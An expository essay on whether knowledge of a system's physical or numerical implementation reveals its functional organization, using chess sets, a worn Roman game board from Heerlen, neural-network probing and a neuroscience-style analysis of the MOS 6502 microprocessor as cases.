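# Whether knowing how a system is built helps identify its functional organization

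## The question and the terms it needs

A system's functional organization is its set of parts, distinguished by what they do, and the way those parts work together to produce its behaviour. Its implementation is the concrete thing that realizes this organization, such as the carved pieces of a board game, the transistors of a chip, the neurons of a brain, or the numbers inside a trained neural network. People who study such systems often know much more about the implementation than about the organization. An archaeologist may have every piece of a game whose rules nobody wrote down. A neuroscientist may have a map of every connection in a small nervous system, and the engineers who train a language model can print out every number in it. A question in all these fields is whether knowing the implementation helps establish what the parts do, and the answer differs from case to case.

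Someone studying a shop's cash register can key in prices, read the totals, time the responses and look for mistakes. They can also take the cover off and see how the register is built. The question is what looking inside adds to what they can learn about its functional organization from the outside.

Observing a system's behaviour can reveal a fair amount about its functional organization, even without examining its internals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that steps through the list and adds one for each letter should do about equally well on both, so the gap is evidence that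 GPT-4 was not using that procedure. But systems with very different internal workings can behave similarly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern neural networks now show much of the behaviour that psychologists once took as a sign of symbolic algorithms in the human mind.

Looking inside a system does not by itself reveal its functional organization. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a similar problem in artificial networks, where researchers know all the learned numbers and the order of the calculations but cannot simply read off what functions the numbers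 perform.

### Kinds and levels

A functional kind is a class of things grouped by what they do, such as rooks, memory registers or motion detectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives two everyday examples, mousetraps and valve lifters. A mousetrap may be a spring on a board or a box with a trapdoor. When physically different things belong to one functional kind, philosophers call it multiple realization. Multiple realizability is the claim that different things could belong to the kind, whether or not any actually do. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 with the example of pain, which mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel although their nervous systems differ a good deal. Some philosophers went on to argue that implementation is therefore irrelevant to psychology, but assessing that conclusion requires evidence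 from actual brains.

The usual vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it is built comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of analysis. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) explains them with Marr's own example, a cash register. The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The register does arithmetic, adding prices. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and the steps it takes with them. It might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level concerns what physically holds the digits and does the carrying, such as a metal wheel with ten notches or a set of electrical states in digital circuits. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the circuits, and other registers may reach the same totals with a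 different algorithm, such as one that uses binary numbers.

McClamrock argues that the number of levels in any system is an empirical matter, rather than always three with physics at the bottom. He concludes that Marr's distinctions are better understood as kinds of question one can ask at each level. For example, one can describe the same computer through its logic gates, the machine-language program it is running, a program in a higher-level language such as Lisp, or the accounting task it performs. A Lisp instruction such as "give the first item on the list" leaves open how the machine stores lists, and another program may carry out the instruction, so an implementation can itself be software.

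This explains why writers on machine learning use the word "implementation" for different things. Ku and colleagues count a network's weights and units as its implementation, and Davies and Khakzar allow for realization in "a physical or software medium". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reserves the implementation level for hardware. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to the process of learning, so the learning procedure is the algorithm and the choice of network design falls under implementation. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, extend the scheme to five levels to assess consciousness in AI systems. These usages conflict only if there is one true bottom level. The weights are the implementation for someone who wants to know the steps by which a network adds two numbers,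 but for an engineer studying the chip on which the network runs, they are part of the program, and the implementation is the circuitry that multiplies them.

Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. One can state the rule for carrying in a mechanical calculator without mentioning its wheels. But nobody wrote down a network's procedure beforehand, and if it has one, researchers have to recover it from the same numbers that implement it.

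The levels also constrain one another. As He and colleagues note, knowledge of the physical system narrows down which algorithms it could be running. A register with no part that could hold a carried digit is not adding by the method taught in school, even if its totals are correct. Ruling out an algorithm in this way is the simplest way implementation can bear on function. Most of the interesting cases are less clear-cut and need an account of evidence that comes in degrees.

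### What makes a rook, and what is evidence of one

Often, what a thing is made of plays no part in making it the kind of thing it is, but is still evidence of its kind. The claim that implementation plays no such part therefore differs from the claim that it is no evidence, although the two sound alike.

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure wrote in *Course in General Linguistics* (1959) that the metal in a coin does not fix its value. A five-franc piece, for example, may contain less than half its worth of silver. Likewise, it doesn't matter whether a letter is written with a pen or a chisel, as long as readers can tell it from the other letters. He made the same point about chess, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, summarizes by saying that the game is the same whether the pieces are wood or ivory. A piece is a rook because the rules let it move any distance along a row or a column, so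 a bottle cap can be a rook if both players agree to treat it as one.

A coin's metal can still be evidence of its value, even though it doesn't determine that value. If a mint struck its larger denominations in silver and its small change in copper, the metal of a coin whose stamp has worn away is a good guide to what the coin was worth. Similarly, a small carved tower in a box of chess pieces is very probably a rook, because carvers have long given rooks that shape. The inference would fail for a set whose maker assigned shapes at random. Evidence from implementation always depends on some such background fact about where the system came from, whether that was a craftsman, a chip designer, evolution or a training procedure.

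The standard way to say how strong a piece of evidence is uses the likelihood ratio. Take two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and an observation E. The ratio is the probability of E if H₁ is true, divided by the probability of E if H₂ is true:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

A ratio above 1 favours H₁, a ratio below 1 favours H₂, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The updated odds are the odds before the observation multiplied by the ratio.

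Suppose an unlabelled piece is either a rook or a bishop, and that the two seem equally likely before a close look, so the odds are 1 to 1. The piece has a flat top. If 90% of rooks in sets of that period have flat tops and 10% of bishops do (these figures are invented), the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 1, and the probability that the piece is a rook rises from 50% to 90%. Now suppose we also learn that the piece is boxwood. If the carver cut rooks and bishops from the same block, boxwood is equally probable for both, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90%. Both facts concern the implementation, but only the flat top is evidence on this question. We can therefore judge whether implementation is informative only for a specific observation and a specific pair of hypotheses.

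The starting odds also matter. If they had been 9 to 1 against a rook, seeing the same flat top would only have made them even.

The ratio has known weaknesses. It compares two hypotheses and gives no information about a third that nobody thought of. It also requires agreement on the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, scientists in many fields do agree on them, but where they do not, each party has its own ratio. Researchers can seldom look up these probabilities for brains and neural networks, so there the ratio is more a disciplined way of asking a question than a measurement.

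*BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, raises a sharper objection. Someone who tries enough alternatives after seeing the data can easily find a rival that fits better. In the chess example, the rival could be that the carver of this particular set had decided to give bishops flat tops. That hypothesis makes the observation certain, so it fits slightly better than the rook hypothesis, but nobody should believe it. It helps to weigh how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand and to state it before looking at the data, but it is best to test it on something other than the observation that suggested it. Sometimes no test separates the rivals because incompatible hypotheses fit all the available evidence equally well, a situation philosophers call underdetermination.

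Evidence that two parts are of the same kind is different from evidence of what that kind does. For example, two matching towers from an unknown game probably follow the same rule, but their match doesn't show what that rule is.

Even parts that are built the same way can have different roles, as McClamrock shows with the carburetor, the device that mixes air and fuel in older car engines. The same physical valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Its shape is equally probable on either hypothesis, a ratio of 1, while its position determines which it is. Similarly, a computer instruction to store the contents of one register at a certain address may record a carried digit at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. To learn a part's role, one usually has to know what surrounds it, and often something about what the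 whole system is for. McClamrock remarks that an investigator who thought the heart was basically a noisemaker would measure the resonance of its chambers.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from many copies of a small one, each carried out by a unit, sometimes called an artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −4. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. If they are 3 and 2, the total is 6 − 8 = −2, and it passes on 0. This unit responds only when the first input is more than twice the second, and one can work that out from the weights without running it.

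Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers the previous one produced, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are the network's activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same once training is over. The weights are loosely comparable to a brain's wiring, and the activations to its activity at a given moment.

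Nobody chooses the weights one by one. As Zednik explains, developers choose the general design, the learning procedure and the material to learn from, and the procedure then finds weights that solve the problem. For a language model, the problem is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of weights to make the correct next token more probable. Knowing that a craftsman followed a custom helps with a chess set, but no craftsman set these weights, so we have to rely on knowledge of the training instead.

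Language models also need embeddings and attention. A network works on numbers, so the model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training sets the values in the table, so they are among the model's weights. (Researchers also use "embedding" for the lists of activations that represent a token in later layers.) Attention lets the model move information between positions in a text. For each token, an attention layer scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and combines information from their positions in those proportions. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model about to produce a verb might draw heavily on "keys" and lightly on "cabinet". The proportions are activations, which vary from sentence to sentence even though the weights used to compute the scores stay the same. The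 transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers of ordinary units.

Davies and Khakzar report that units and functions often do not correspond one to one: several units may jointly encode one property, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. A unit is part of the implementation, but whether it is also part of the functional organization has to be investigated. Researchers call a subset of units and connections a circuit when they propose it as the mechanism of one behaviour. A circuit may span several layers and include only a small share of the units in any of them.

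### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow come from fields with different habits, and the same four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the investigators know of the implementation?
2. Which hypotheses about the functional organization were in competition?
3. Was the observation more probable under one of those hypotheses than under the others?
4. What independent check was there on the answer?

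In a 2018 experiment that Zednik recounts, Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that could evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time. At least two strategies can do this. A recursive strategy works out each bracket when it closes: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total from left to right, flipping signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both give −1, so the final answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

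The two strategies differ in the intermediate values they compute. Just after the symbol 3, a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −1, and one that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 6. The researchers had access to the activations and trained small secondary networks to read intermediate values out of them. The values fitted the cumulative strategy better. This gives good answers to the first three questions, because both hypotheses were under consideration in advance and predicted different numbers.

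The fourth is harder because, as Zednik points out, a readout of this kind gives no obvious way to intervene on the network. Without an intervention, one cannot be sure that the network uses the value that the secondary network finds in it. Zednik describes another 2018 experiment, by Bau and colleagues, that did include an intervention. In a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings, the researchers identified units whose activity correlated with the presence of trees. When they switched those units off, a procedure known as ablation, the trees disappeared from the pictures and the overall image quality did not suffer.

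## What the shape of pieces and the wear on a board reveal about a game

Suppose someone who has never heard of chess finds a set without the rules. Each side has 16 pieces. Eight are small and look the same, six form three matching pairs, and the last two match nothing else on their side. The stranger would probably guess that the eight small pieces are one kind and that each pair is another. That guess is correct. The small pieces are pawns, the pairs are rooks, knights and bishops, and the two unmatched pieces are the king and queen.

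It could have been wrong in a great many ways. The number of ways to split 16 pieces into groups of 8, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 is

16! / (8! × 2! × 2! × 2! × 1! × 1!) ÷ (3! × 2!) = 64,864,800 ÷ 12 = 5,405,400

We divide by 12 because swapping the names of the three pairs, or of the two single pieces, doesn't change the split. Only one of these splits matches the way the pieces move. A maker who used shape to mark kind would produce that match every time, while one who kept the group sizes but assigned shapes at random would produce it in about one of every 5.4 million sets.

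The stranger doesn't know how the pieces move and so can't see that match, but watching part of a game would help. Of the 120 ways to pick two of the 16 pieces, 31 give two of the same kind (28 pairs of pawns and one pair each of rooks, knights and bishops). If shapes were assigned at random, two pieces that look alike would therefore follow the same rule about 26% of the time. Seeing one such pair move alike gives a likelihood ratio of 120/31, or nearly 4, in favour of the idea that shape marks kind. Seeing all eight small pieces follow one rule gives a ratio of 12,870.

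None of this gives the stranger the rule itself. Open Culture's *The Bauhaus Chess Set Where the Form of the Pieces Artfully Show* (2021) notes that the knight's shape does not suggest its move. The sculptor Josef Hartwig designed an exception at the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design. According to Bauhaus Kooperation's *Bauhaus Chess Set (Model XVI)*, his 1924 pieces use crosses, squares and circles to show the direction of play. The bishop, for example, is a diagonal cross. Even so, a stranger would first have to guess that the shapes represented movement, and experience with most chess sets would suggest the opposite.

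### Sets where sorting by shape goes wrong

A piece's shape may mark something other than its kind, or the players may mark kind by something other than shape. Both happen in real games, and they are a more serious worry than the possibility that the shapes are random, which is easy to rule out.

In draughts (checkers), all the men look the same and start with the same powers. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king, and the players show this by stacking a second man on top of it. A stranger with the box would correctly put all the men in one kind, but would miss the king altogether, because no single object in the box is a king. Chess handles the same sort of change differently. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, a player whose pawn reaches the far row must exchange it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so a new role comes with a new object. (FIDE is the international chess federation.)

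Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, uses flat five-sided tiles that differ only a little in size, so players tell them apart by the characters written on them. Sorting by outline would group several kinds together, but someone who can't read Japanese could sort the tiles by matching the characters. The most likely mistake would be to separate the two kings, because their characters often differ by a single stroke. Most tiles have a second character on the back, which a player turns up when the piece gains new powers.

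Go stones are identical apart from their colour, and the rules treat them all alike, so sorting them by shape correctly groups them as one kind of piece. But shape shows almost nothing that a player would want to know about a particular stone. One stone may be the only link between two groups while another can no longer be saved from capture, and, as with the carburetor valve, they differ only in where they sit.

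Stratego is designed to hide the ranks of a player's pieces from the opponent. Each player has 40 pieces of various ranks, and a piece shows its rank only on the side facing its owner. Every piece looks the same from across the table, so its appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1. The opponent has to infer its rank from its behaviour instead. A piece that moves can't be a bomb or the flag, and in the classic rules one that crosses several squares in a turn must be a scout.

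Decorative chess sets have the opposite problem, with too many differences. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Chessmen (29)* describes an Austrian set in ivory and horn whose white pawns are threshers with flails and whose dark pawns are mowers with scythes. The principal pieces are identical on the two sides. A stranger who sorted the set by shape would count two kinds of pawn, but the shapes mark which side a pawn belongs to. Another set, sold by Chess Antiques Online, has pawns with individual faces, one of them the god Pan. Around 1300 Jacobus de Cessolis wrote a book that used chess to describe society, and the manuscript dealer Les Enluminures lists a farmer, a tailor, a doctor and a thief among his pawns. A stranger sorting the pawns of a set carved from that book would count eight kinds with one member each.

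The shapes of chess pieces are informative because players need to tell the kinds apart by looking, often quickly and across a table. FIDE (2025) therefore requires that players be able to recognise every piece from about two metres, that the king's top differ clearly from the queen's, and that the bishop's top differ from the pawn's. In an older English pattern called the Barleycorn, the queen looked too much like the king, which, according to the type foundry Shinntype, opened the way for the Staunton pattern now used in tournaments. Colour can't be felt, so IBCA's *Rules of Chess*, written for blind and partially sighted players, calls for slightly raised black squares and special marks on the black pieces.

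A stranger can sometimes tell from the set itself whether this need applied. In Collectors Weekly's *The Art of War*, the collector Crumiller explains that ornamental sets are easy to recognise because they are so intricate and fragile. In a set made for play, the pieces fit on their squares and stay visible behind one another. So it would be reasonable to trust the shapes in a sturdy, plain set and to be wary of them in a delicate one where each pawn has a different face.

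Archaeologists face the same problem with less evidence. *Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (Browne, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) discusses a wooden board and six glass pieces from the tomb of a Germanic chieftain at Poprad in Slovakia. The pieces come in two sizes, which could mean that there were two kinds of piece or that the glassmaker was not very precise. Six pieces are too few to tell. More might settle the question, since two kinds should form two clusters of sizes and imprecise work should produce a spread.

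### Why a board's pattern is a weak guide to its rules

Boards are often the only part of an old game to survive, and the same board can serve different games. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2021) gives the example of an ancient eight-spoked wheel from Assos, in Turkey. Historians usually assume it was for Round Merels, a small relative of Nine Men's Morris in which players try to line up their pieces. Maori players in New Zealand used the same design for Mu Torere, where the aim is to leave the opponent with no move. The pattern alone therefore gives little evidence of whether players were trying to line up their pieces or block their opponent.

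One can also test a proposed set of rules by playing the game. The German historian Carl Blümlein published rules for Round Merels in 1918, and they stood until a 2014 analysis found that players could exploit endless cycles of moves. A flaw like that is some evidence against the rules, since people tend not to keep playing broken games. If the rules play well, that is much weaker evidence in their favour. Browne and colleagues mention that the game designer Fred Horn received a picture of some graffiti, chose to treat it as a board, and designed rules for it. His success did not make it any more likely that anyone had played a game on it.

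### The stone from Heerlen

*Ludus Coriovalli* (Crist, Piette and colleagues, *Antiquity*, February 2026) used another kind of evidence, the damage left by play. It examined a piece of white French limestone, 212 by 145 mm, in the Roman museum at Heerlen, a Dutch city built on the Roman town of Coriovallum. Someone shaped the stone's sides, smoothed its top and cut lines into it that form roughly a long octagon inside a rectangle. The style of working suggests that a late Roman owner recut it from an older architectural piece, but almost nothing is known about where in Heerlen it came from. No other known object has the same pattern.

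The researchers considered several uses besides a game. The lines don't match any recognisable building plan, and they are too imprecise to be the geometrical drawings that guided stonecutters. The stone is also too thick to be a blank for decorative tiles. This left a game board as a good candidate, but the researchers could not conclude more from the shape alone, so they examined the wear.

Roman playing pieces were typically flat or domed counters of glass or stone, and those from Coriovallum are at most 20 mm across. A tall chess pawn gives the fingers something to hold. A flat counter doesn't, so the easiest way to move it is to push it along the line, and hard glass or stone rubbing over soft limestone gradually wears the limestone down. If people had played on this stone, the wear should lie within about 20 mm of the lines. (A counter centred on its line would touch only 10 mm on either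 side, so the limit leaves room for careless pushing.)

The stone fits this expectation fairly well. A smooth zone visible to the naked eye runs along one diagonal, and its edge is parallel to the line, 16 to 18 mm away. A depth map, made from photographs under different lighting, showed that the surface is generally lower around the lines and revealed other smooth zones that aren't visible to the naked eye. Under a microscope, the grains in these zones are level and smooth. Elsewhere on the top they are uneven and rounded, much like those on the underside. Grinding food or pigment would also smooth limestone, but there would be no reason for that wear to follow the lines.

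The heavy wear on one diagonal was the useful clue to the rules, because different games send pieces along different lines. To find out which games would do this, the researchers needed a list of candidate boards and rules. The carving is imprecise enough that they could read the lines as six different boards. For rules, they searched the database of Ludii, a program that can play many traditional games from a written description, for European games on boards with 20 or fewer playing points. The search gave two main types:

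- In blocking games, one player usually has more pieces and tries to trap the other's. An example is haretavl, a Scandinavian game of hounds against a hare.
- In alignment games, each player has three pieces and tries to get them in a row.

Blocking games are rare in Europe, so the researchers also included ones from larger boards. They then varied the number of pieces, the starting positions and who moved first, which produced 130 configurations, 112 of them variants of haretavl.

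For each configuration, two computer players played each other 1,000 times, with one second of computing time per move. They used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, skipping any that can't affect the choice. Ludii recorded how often pieces travelled along each line.

The boards' symmetry complicated the comparison. A right-handed person may favour the diagonal on the right, but a program would use that diagonal and its mirror image about equally over many games, so the simulated wear would even out. The researchers therefore flipped or rotated the simulated games, where the symmetry allowed, so that the heavily used lines coincided.

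They first discarded any configuration in which no diagonal got at least twice the average use, and then inspected the rest one at a time. To pass, a configuration had to meet these conditions:

- The diagonal worn on the stone had to be among the most-used lines.
- Only the bottom and side edges next to that diagonal could get more use than it did, because the wear on these three lines runs together.
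- The centre line, which has very little wear, could get no more than average use.
- No more than a third of the lines could go unused.

Heavy use near the corner on the opposite side was acceptable, because the microscope had shown some wear there.

All nine configurations that passed were blocking games. Seven had four pieces against two, with the pieces starting on the board, and two had three against two. Eight of the nine passed with or without the adjustment for symmetry. In the most common result, one player starts with four pieces along one end of the rectangle and tries to trap the opponent's two, which start at the other end.

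### How much the wear narrows down the rules

Nine out of nine is only modest evidence for a blocking game, because most of the candidates were blocking games. Suppose the type of game made no difference, and nine of the 130 configurations had passed at random. All nine would be variants of haretavl about 25% of the time, and the chance of nine blocking games would be higher still if any of the 18 configurations that aren't haretavl variants were also blocking games. So on the count alone, the likelihood ratio in favour of blocking games is at most about 4, which is about as much evidence as the stranger got from watching one matching pair of chess pieces move alike. The ratio may be lower, because seven of the nine are close variants of one game and are likely to pass or fail together.

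The simulations narrowed the possibilities more among blocking games. At least 112 of the configurations were blocking games and only nine of those passed, so the wear counts against more than 90% of them. But it doesn't identify a single set of rules. Crist and colleagues point out that people could have varied who moved first or where the pieces started between games and still produced the same wear. They call the four-against-two game a likely candidate but say that rules they didn't think of might also fit.

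The wear doesn't show which board the maker intended either. Each of the six readings of the lines produced at least one match, although at most one can be correct. The researchers lean towards the board with a single playing point where the diagonals meet the centre line, because on the alternatives a counter would cover three points and players would argue about which one it was on. This argument is sensible, and it is based on the size of the pieces rather than on the simulations.

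Another limit is that people recorded the candidate games' rules in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, mainly in Scandinavia, well over a thousand years after the Romans left Heerlen. Archaeologists have found earlier haretavl boards, from tenth- or eleventh-century Dublin and fourteenth-century Latvia, and some Roman graffiti have the same layouts as later blocking games from France, Italy and Greece. But no Roman text describes a blocking game, and the list could not have included a game that died out without descendants.

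The computer players that stand in for people make close to the best moves available, while people play for fun and make mistakes. Crist and colleagues argue that this difference matters less here than it would in chess, because people can play such small games nearly as well as a program can. That seems right for experienced players, but many beginners may have played on a board in a Roman town.

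The main evidence that the stone was a game board is its wear. Dennis Soemers, one of the study's co-authors, says in Maastricht University's *Thanks to AI, we can play a Roman game again* that Ludii will always find rules for a pattern of lines like this one, so finding playable rules is about as probable if the stone was a game as if it was not. Wear that follows the lines is better evidence, but Crist and colleagues name three other ways it could have arisen. A mason may have been smoothing away old guidelines, the stone may have been a tool for shaping objects, or something may have happened to it after people discarded it. They conclude that it was most likely a game board. The university was less cautious and announced that the stone is a game and that its rules are now known.

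In Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery*, the archaeologist Véronique Dasen, who was not on the team, calls the study groundbreaking and suggests that colleagues look again at Roman graffiti that might be boards for similar games. The anthropologist Jacqueline Meier, also outside the team, notes that researchers could say more if they knew the stone's original setting. Counters lying beside it, for example, would have been evidence of play independent of the wear.

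The study lacks an independent check of that kind. The researchers chose the nine configurations because they fit the wear, so they can't use the same wear to confirm them. A second stone with this pattern would help, especially if it had the same worn diagonal. Researchers could also test the method on worn boards for a game whose rules are known, such as Nine Men's Morris. If simulated play under the right rules reproduced the wear on those boards, and play under other rules did not, we would have more reason to trust the Heerlen result.

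## What neuroscience methods recover from a fully mapped microprocessor

The Heerlen researchers had nothing to check their rules against. Findings about a microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, are easier to check because people designed it and engineers have documented what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much of a chip's known organization standard methods of brain research would recover. They used the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

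The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Eight-bit registers hold the numbers in use (a bit is a 0 or a 1). The arithmetic logic unit, or ALU, adds and subtracts, and its results usually go to a register called the accumulator. A clock signal synchronizes the parts.

Jonas and Kording also had a complete map of the implementation. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe how they photographed the chip, stripped it down to the silicon, photographed it again, and used the two images to work out where the transistors were and how they connected. They made 8 errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected each one as they went. The map contains 3,510 transistors, each a three-terminal switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current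 can pass between the other two. A simulator based on the map can run the original games.

The researchers simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, so the simulation covered only what the chip does as they start up. It recorded the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

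### Sorting and disabling the transistors

The first method used only the wiring. An algorithm grouped transistors with similar connections, taking into account how far apart they were. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015) had already tried this on the part of the 6502 that contains three registers. One group consisted of transistors that help hold a bit from one clock tick to the next. Two others were mostly parts of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

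In 2015 the researchers wrote that computer architects would recognize these groups, but in 2017 they called the same result "superficially impressive" and pointed out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor. That objection is weak, because physically identical parts can have different roles, and the groups do match real roles. A better reason for caution is that sorting the transistors did not reveal what each group did, and the researchers needed the original schematics to find out. Sorting by connections can still be useful in biology. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that it separates some types of neuron that are hard to tell apart by shape.

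Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This is the chip's version of a lesion study, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal or a patient can no longer do after brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors (45%) had no effect on the games, while disabling any one of 1,560 (44%) stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

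None of those 186 transistors is specific to Donkey Kong. A game is a list of instructions in memory, and the 6502's transistors carry out simple steps, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. If only Donkey Kong needs a certain step before its first frame, damaging a transistor that carries out that step will stop only Donkey Kong. The same thing would happen if the transistor were devoted to Donkey Kong, so the result is about equally likely under either explanation.

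### Recording the chip's activity

Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of what an animal sees, and plot the result as a tuning curve. For the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel in Space Invaders. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper directly helps set the brightness. The researchers think the apparent preference probably came from differences between stages of the game.

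Among 64 of the microprocessor's transistors with roughly average activity, most pairs showed only very weak correlations in their switching, which would suggest that they work independently. Yet the group as a whole switched together in ways that independent transistors would not. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, and some neuroscientists hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces this pattern through very simple interactions, so the pattern alone is poor evidence about how the parts interact.

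Other brain recordings average the activity of many cells in a region. The researchers imitated these by averaging the transistor switching around a point, with weights that fell off over about half a millimetre. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* gives the chip's size as 4 by 3.5 mm, so this averaging is quite coarse. The averages had different rhythms in different regions, and the spread of frequencies resembled the brain's. In the 6502, these rhythms are side effects of the computation. Many neuroscientists would take such a spread as a sign that a system has organized itself close to a tipping point, but this is a very implausible account of the chip.

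The researchers then used these averages to test which regions influence which. Their method, Granger causality, predicts a region's activity from its own past and then checks whether adding another region's past improves the prediction. It correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether a sum was too large, and that the registers affect the accumulator. But it also found an influence between two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although the parts work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. Someone who didn't know the chip would have had no way to tell which findings were correct. The researchers had also made the task easier by placing their recording sites in regions whose functions they already knew.

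The last method, dimension reduction, described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. For Space Invaders, the researchers used six and compared each with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six followed the two phases of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real features of the chip's organization. However, the researchers had chosen six because it gave the most interpretable results, and they reported the clearest of 150 possible matches. Without the list of known signals, they would have found some regular rhythms but not known what they were for.

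None of these analyses recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or revealed that the chip contains an adder.

### How engineers read the same chip

Engineers begin with photographs of the die, the bare piece of silicon inside the package. On the 6502 they can see areas of silicon treated to conduct electricity, polysilicon wires, and metal wires on top. The engineer Balazs Beregnyei drew a schematic of the chip from his own photograph. His *6502 Guideline to Reverse Engineering v1.0* gives the most important rule, that a transistor can exist only where a polysilicon wire crosses treated silicon. *Reverse-engineering the Z-80* (2013) notes of a similar chip that polysilicon looks the same whether it is a plain wire or part of a transistor, so one has to look at what it crosses.

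Transistors combine into logic gates, small circuits that compute one bit from others. Suppose a photograph shows an output wire connected to the power supply through a pull-up, a component that holds the wire at 1 unless something stronger pulls it down to 0. The wire is also connected to ground through two switches, one after the other, one controlled by input A and the other by input B. When A and B are both 1, the path to ground is complete and the output falls to 0. When either input is 0, the path is broken and the output stays at 1. This is a NAND gate. If the switches are side by side instead, either one can complete the path, which makes the circuit a NOR gate.

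| A | B | Output with switches in a row (NAND) | Output with switches side by side (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Given how transistors behave, two connected in series can't compute NOR, so seeing that layout rules NOR out. This inference is much stronger than any that archaeologists could draw from the stone at Heerlen.

The gates also help explain why the lesion results were hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it permanently on. If the transistor for A is stuck on, the NOR gate always outputs 0, while the NAND gate still inverts B. Whether a game still runs may therefore depend on how the neighbouring transistors are arranged, as well as on whether the game needs that gate.

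Photographs of the chip don't show which transistors are pull-ups, because the treatment that makes them different is invisible. *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors*, a page from the project that mapped the chip, explains that its members had to find them by "deduction and guesswork". Knowing that a logic gate usually has a single pull-up, whose control terminal connects to the gate's output, they identified 1,018 pull-ups in addition to the 3,510 switches. Knowledge of what circuits do had therefore helped to complete the map before Jonas and Kording began.

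Engineers can recognize some larger parts by their regular layout. In *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), Ken Shirriff, who writes about the insides of old chips, identifies the rectangular grid across the top fifth of the die as the decoder. The registers and the ALU are in the bottom half, in eight horizontal strips, one for each bit. *Development of the MOS Technology 6502* identifies a NOR gate that occurs eight times in the ALU. A regular pattern could be either storage or a lookup table, but engineers can usually tell which from the circuits inside it. A one-bit register contains two inverters that continually refresh the bit by feeding each other. The decoder is a grid of NOR gates that share many of their inputs.

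NESdev Wiki's *6507 Decode ROM*, written by enthusiasts of old game consoles, lists all 130 lines of that grid. Each line becomes active when the instruction contains a certain pattern of bits, and most do so only at a certain step. Fifteen lines are exact duplicates of others, probably because the designers had no room to run a wire from the first copy to where they needed the signal. The duplicates are therefore not evidence of extra functions.

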